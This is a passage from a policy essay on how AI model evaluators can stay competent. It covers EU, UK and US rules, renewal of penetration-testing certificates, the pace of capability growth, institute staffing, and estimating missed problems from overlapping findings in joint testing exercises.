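Appendix 3.5 requires companies to bring in independent evaluators as well, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody adequately qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This second exception is a problem for anyone who wants to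 raise the standard, because stricter qualifications make an unsuccessful search more likely.

### Scoring evaluators in Brussels

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that the experts responded positively but raised some concerns, and that the Office's views may change as the field develops.

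The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for people with experience running high-quality evaluations or a record of influential work on how to govern them. Such people know the job best, but they would also be among the first to receive a score, so they stand to benefit from criteria they already meet.

A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November asks whether these evaluators should have public qualification tiers and who would assign them. It also asks how to credit work that an evaluator can't discuss because of a confidentiality agreement. This matters for keeping up to date because an evaluator's most recent work is often confidential.

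Another idea for discussion is to rotate individual evaluators. This would stop them from growing too close to a company, but each replacement would have to learn the company's models and tools from the beginning.

The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 68 of the EU AI Act, *Scientific panel of independent experts*, requires the Commission to choose panel members for their "up-to-date scientific or technical expertise", and Article 92 applies the same criteria to experts who carry out evaluations. This is probably the closest European law comes to requiring evaluators to have recent expertise, though it does not specify how recent the expertise must be or set a test for it.

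The detailed procedure does little to enforce it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission keep a standing list of experts and pick from it without a new selection. The regulation sets no expiry date for the list, although the call that creates a list could set one. The Commission can dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information. It can also dismiss an expert if the company under evaluation proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, but a company has little reason to complain about an evaluator who is likely to miss something.

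An expert's recent practice may even count against them under the independence rules. The Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, as well as earlier appointments by the Commission itself. Both give evaluators a way to work with current models.

### Plans for a British profession

The UK has started with the whole occupation of AI assurance, which covers any independent check on whether an AI system is trustworthy, including bias audits of recruitment software and tests for dangerous capabilities. The government's science and technology department, DSIT, set out its plans in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025.

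DSIT's roadmap considers three ways to guarantee quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they follow, or accrediting the firms that employ them. DSIT decided that it was too early to certify firms. The market is too young to "develop generalisable requirements", according to the roadmap as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025). Some private certificates exist, but Burges Salmon's *Trusted third-party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that the UK's national accreditation body has not accredited them.

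DSIT instead backed a consortium, which started work in June 2026 and is chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the consortium's first-year tasks, which include writing a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that different kinds of assurance require. The consortium will also work out what information assurance providers need from the companies they assess.

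The skills framework is the part most relevant to evaluators, and its usefulness will depend on how specific it is. A requirement to "understand capability elicitation" would stay valid for years, but evaluators with outdated methods could still meet it. They would fail a requirement to know how success rates change with the token budget, but someone would have to revise that requirement several times a year.

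Most of the people who will need these skills have probably not entered the occupation yet. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* cites an estimate that the British assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year, if the government removes barriers to AI adoption. Given that forecast, the consortium is likely to concentrate on training newcomers and may leave renewing older skills until later.

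### Illinois and the US Congress

Illinois has gone further than other American states. Its July 2026 law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets the definition, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

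Illinois's AI safety law requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins also mentions, in its summary, experience employing or contracting specialists, which suggests that a firm could qualify through the experts it brings in.

These auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but they won't necessarily test any models. An auditor could confirm that a company had run every evaluation it promised, even if the evaluations were two years out of date. To notice that they were outdated, the auditor would need much the same current knowledge as an evaluator.

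The debate in Congress has been about whether evaluators should need a licence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which would not require one. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals, none of which had become law by early December. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would then be responsible for keeping those evaluators competent, whether or not it licensed outside evaluators.

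Unlike a certificate, a licence is required to do the work. Companies usually choose their own outside evaluators, and a company in a hurry might prefer one that finds few problems. A regulator that could revoke licences would give evaluators a reason to resist that pressure and to stay up to date. But the regulator would first have to know what a competent evaluator can do, and then keep learning as fast as the evaluators it licensed.

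### Certifying people, accrediting organisations, or waiting

The case for certifying people is that they take their skills with them when they change employers. An organisation can lose its only virologist while its name, procedures and reputation stay the same. An examiner can also give a person a practical test, such as a set of transcripts with planted flaws, and get a result within a day.

But an organisation can fail even when its staff know enough, as AISI did over internet access. An accreditor could look for such weaknesses by asking whether an organisation reviews its assumptions when a much stronger model arrives, how it chooses token budgets, and who checks the isolation of its test environments. In other fields, the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. Applying that practice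 to AI evaluation would let accreditors check how well an organisation performs as well as what its documents say.

The British government also has a sound reason for waiting, since an accreditor needs settled requirements to inspect against. A list of requirements written in the summer of 2025 would probably have accepted token budgets that AISI found inadequate a few months later, and organisations would then have had a reason to keep using them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

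Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Suppose that uncertified evaluators find a dangerous capability 50% of the time and certified ones find it 60% of the time, but that a quarter of models get no outside evaluation because too few people hold the certificate. The average chance of an outside evaluator finding the capability would fall to

0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

At these rates, certification helps only if at least 83% of models still get an outside evaluation (0.50/0.60). The numbers are invented, but the exception in the EU code makes the problem real.

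One alternative is to rely on disagreement between evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies to embed several organisations with deep expertise and to let them report where their conclusions differ. This approach needs no official definition of competence, but it is expensive, and evaluators who trained in the same place may agree because they share a blind spot.

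A reasonable compromise would be to publish evaluators' results on practical tests without yet requiring them to pass. Clients and regulators could see who had kept up, and an examiner could replace an outdated test without taking away anyone's right to work.

### How penetration testers renew their certificates

Penetration testers break into an organisation's computer systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Like AI evaluators, they look for faults that nobody has listed, and the systems they test keep changing. Most of their main certificates expire.

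| Certificate | Valid for | How to renew |
|---|---|---|
| CompTIA PenTest+ | 3 years | 60 units of continuing education, or an exam |
| GIAC Penetration Tester | 4 years | 36 continuing education credits, or the exam again |
| OffSec OSCP+ | 3 years | A practical exam, or continuing education |
| CREST Registered Penetration Tester | 3 years | The exam again |

The OffSec exam is the most like the job. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another 24 to write a report on how they did it. OffSec used to award only the OSCP, a certificate that never expires. Since November 2024, people who pass also receive the OSCP+, which expires after three years unless they renew it. Employers can therefore tell who has shown recent competence and who only passed in the past. The same arrangement would suit AI evaluation, because an evaluator who had been away for two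 years could keep credit for her earlier achievement without presenting it as current.

Penetration testing also shows that schemes can set requirements for both people and firms. CREST certifies individuals and accredits the companies they work for. In the UK's CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test government systems, and those companies must use suitably qualified people to lead the work.

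The renewal rules are a weaker check on skill than the exams. Three of the four certificates in the table allow holders to renew by collecting credits, which they can earn from courses or conferences without having to break into a system. The evidence from engineers and doctors gives little reason to think that hours of study show competence. The certificates' terms also don't appear to be based on measurements of how fast testers' skills go out of date. A three-year term may be tolerable in a field where companies leave weaknesses unrepaired for years, because testers can still find real problems using older knowledge.

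### How long a certificate for evaluators could last

A rough way to judge a renewal period is to ask how much the models would change during it. If a measured capability doubles every d months, then over a period of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

In its most recent estimate, from February 2026, AISI found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete 80% of the time within 2.5 million tokens doubles every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models alongside ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

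| Renewal period | Growth if d = 4.7 months | If d = 5.7 months | If d = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.9-fold | 4.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 3 years | 202-fold | 80-fold | 23-fold |
| 5 years | about 7,000-fold | about 1,500-fold | 181-fold |

The choice of estimate changes the answer by a factor of about two over one year and nearly 40 over five years, so the bottom row is not a forecast. With the smaller token budget, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours. Multiplying that by 7,000 gives a task of about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work, which no existing test could measure. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

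The true pace may well be faster than the table assumes. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than the trend of doubling every 4.7 months. The past year's trend was also about 60% steeper with the larger token budget. If the whole trend were that much steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and growth over one year would be 17-fold instead of 5.9-fold.

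None of this means that an evaluator's skills lose five-sixths of their value in a year. Knowing how to plan a test, read a log file or recognise a working exploit remains useful when models can do longer tasks. To connect the two rates, suppose that each doubling makes a share s of an evaluator's knowledge obsolete. After T months without any learning, the share still current would be

(1 − s)^(T/d)

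With d at 4.7 months and s at 2%, 95% of her knowledge would be current after one year and 77% after five. With the same growth in capability but s at 10%, the figures would be 76% and 26%. A five-year certificate might be acceptable in the first case, but even three years would be too long in the second, because only 45% of her knowledge would still be current.

Nobody appears to have measured s. An institute could start by counting how many steps in its written test procedures it had to change after each major release. But an average would hide how suddenly knowledge often goes out of date. For example, the usual token budgets were roughly adequate until late 2025 and badly misleading within months. Evaluators' skills can also become obsolete when models' capabilities haven't grown, as when a developer blocks a familiar jailbreak. A specialist in biology might also need a different interval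 from a specialist in hacking.

These objections are reasons to tie renewal to events as well as dates. An evaluator might take a short practical test every quarter, and an extra one whenever a release changed how models had to be tested. At AISI's rate, models' hacking ability would grow about 1.6-fold in a quarter. A certificate valid for longer could still cover the parts of the job that change slowly.

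### Hiring, pay and training at the institutes

Institutes keep their knowledge current largely by hiring people who already have it. AISI has advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, by adding a special allowance to civil service salaries. That is high for the British government, but the leading AI developers can pay far more. Someone who has just left a developer knows how its newest models behave, but that knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave.

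No institute appears to publish turnover figures for its evaluators, and nobody seems to have surveyed how much time they spend learning. Turnover figures would also be hard to interpret. If a fifth of a team left each year, the institute would lose people who remembered why it had made certain decisions, but it could replace them with people who had recently worked on current models. Low turnover could mean that a team is stable and skilled, or that other employers aren't trying to recruit its members.

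AISI's job adverts have also offered a training stipend and five days a year for learning and development, which is about 2% of a working year. Evaluators presumably learn much more from the work itself, especially since AISI often gets models before release. But practice teaches people little about things they never notice, as with the doctors and pilots.

Staff exchanges are another way to spread current knowledge. When the British and American institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, they said they would explore exchanging staff. Neither has published an account of what any exchange achieved. In May 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good evaluation practice and share research findings. This costs less than moving people, but it leaves out what colleagues learn by watching each other work.

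Institutes can also put what they know into software and written procedures. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for free in May 2024, and other evaluators now build their tests with it. When someone improves how Inspect runs an agent, every team that updates benefits, including teams that hadn't known about the problem. A fault in Inspect would spread the same way, and several teams could get the same wrong answer.

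In July 2026 an international network of government institutes published its first shared guidance for outside evaluators. AISI says it covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation, keep results comparable, and improve elicitation over repeated attempts. Comparability needs particular care because two teams can use the same tasks with different settings or scoring rules. AISI says network members also agree that evaluators should report how uncertain their results are and build realistic scaffolding. Newcomers who follow such guidance will avoid many old mistakes, but they will also repeat any mistakes it contains until someone revises it.

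### Joint testing exercises

Several institutes have tested the same models and compared their results. The first exercise was in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. A second exercise, in early 2025, compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages.

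By July 2025 a larger group was testing AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The participants were more interested in their methods than in ranking the models. They studied, for example, how token limits and the number of attempts affected an agent's success, several months before AISI and Irregular showed how misleading a low token limit had become. This is good evidence that joint work helps evaluators ask the right questions, but it didn't by itself make them change the limits they set.

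The exercises so far have mostly compared scores on tasks that the institutes agreed on beforehand. A more demanding version would give each institute the same model and let it decide what to look for. The overlap between their findings would then help to estimate what everyone had missed. If one institute finds a problems, another finds b, and c of these are the same, then

estimated total = a × b / c

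Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one institute finds 12 dangerous behaviours, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 15, of which the institutes have found 14. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimate is 30, of which they have found 18.

The overlap also lets each institute estimate its own detection rate without planted flaws. In the first case, the second institute found 8 of the 12 problems that the first institute had confirmed, or 67%, but in the second case it found only 33%. An institute whose rate fell from one exercise to the next, while its partners' rates held steady, would have good reason to suspect it was falling behind.

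The formula assumes that the institutes work independently and that all the problems are equally easy to find. Institutes that share software, guidance and former colleagues will tend to find the same problems, which makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimated total too low. If a harmless ability were planted in the model beforehand and every institute missed it, that would reveal a gap in their shared methods.
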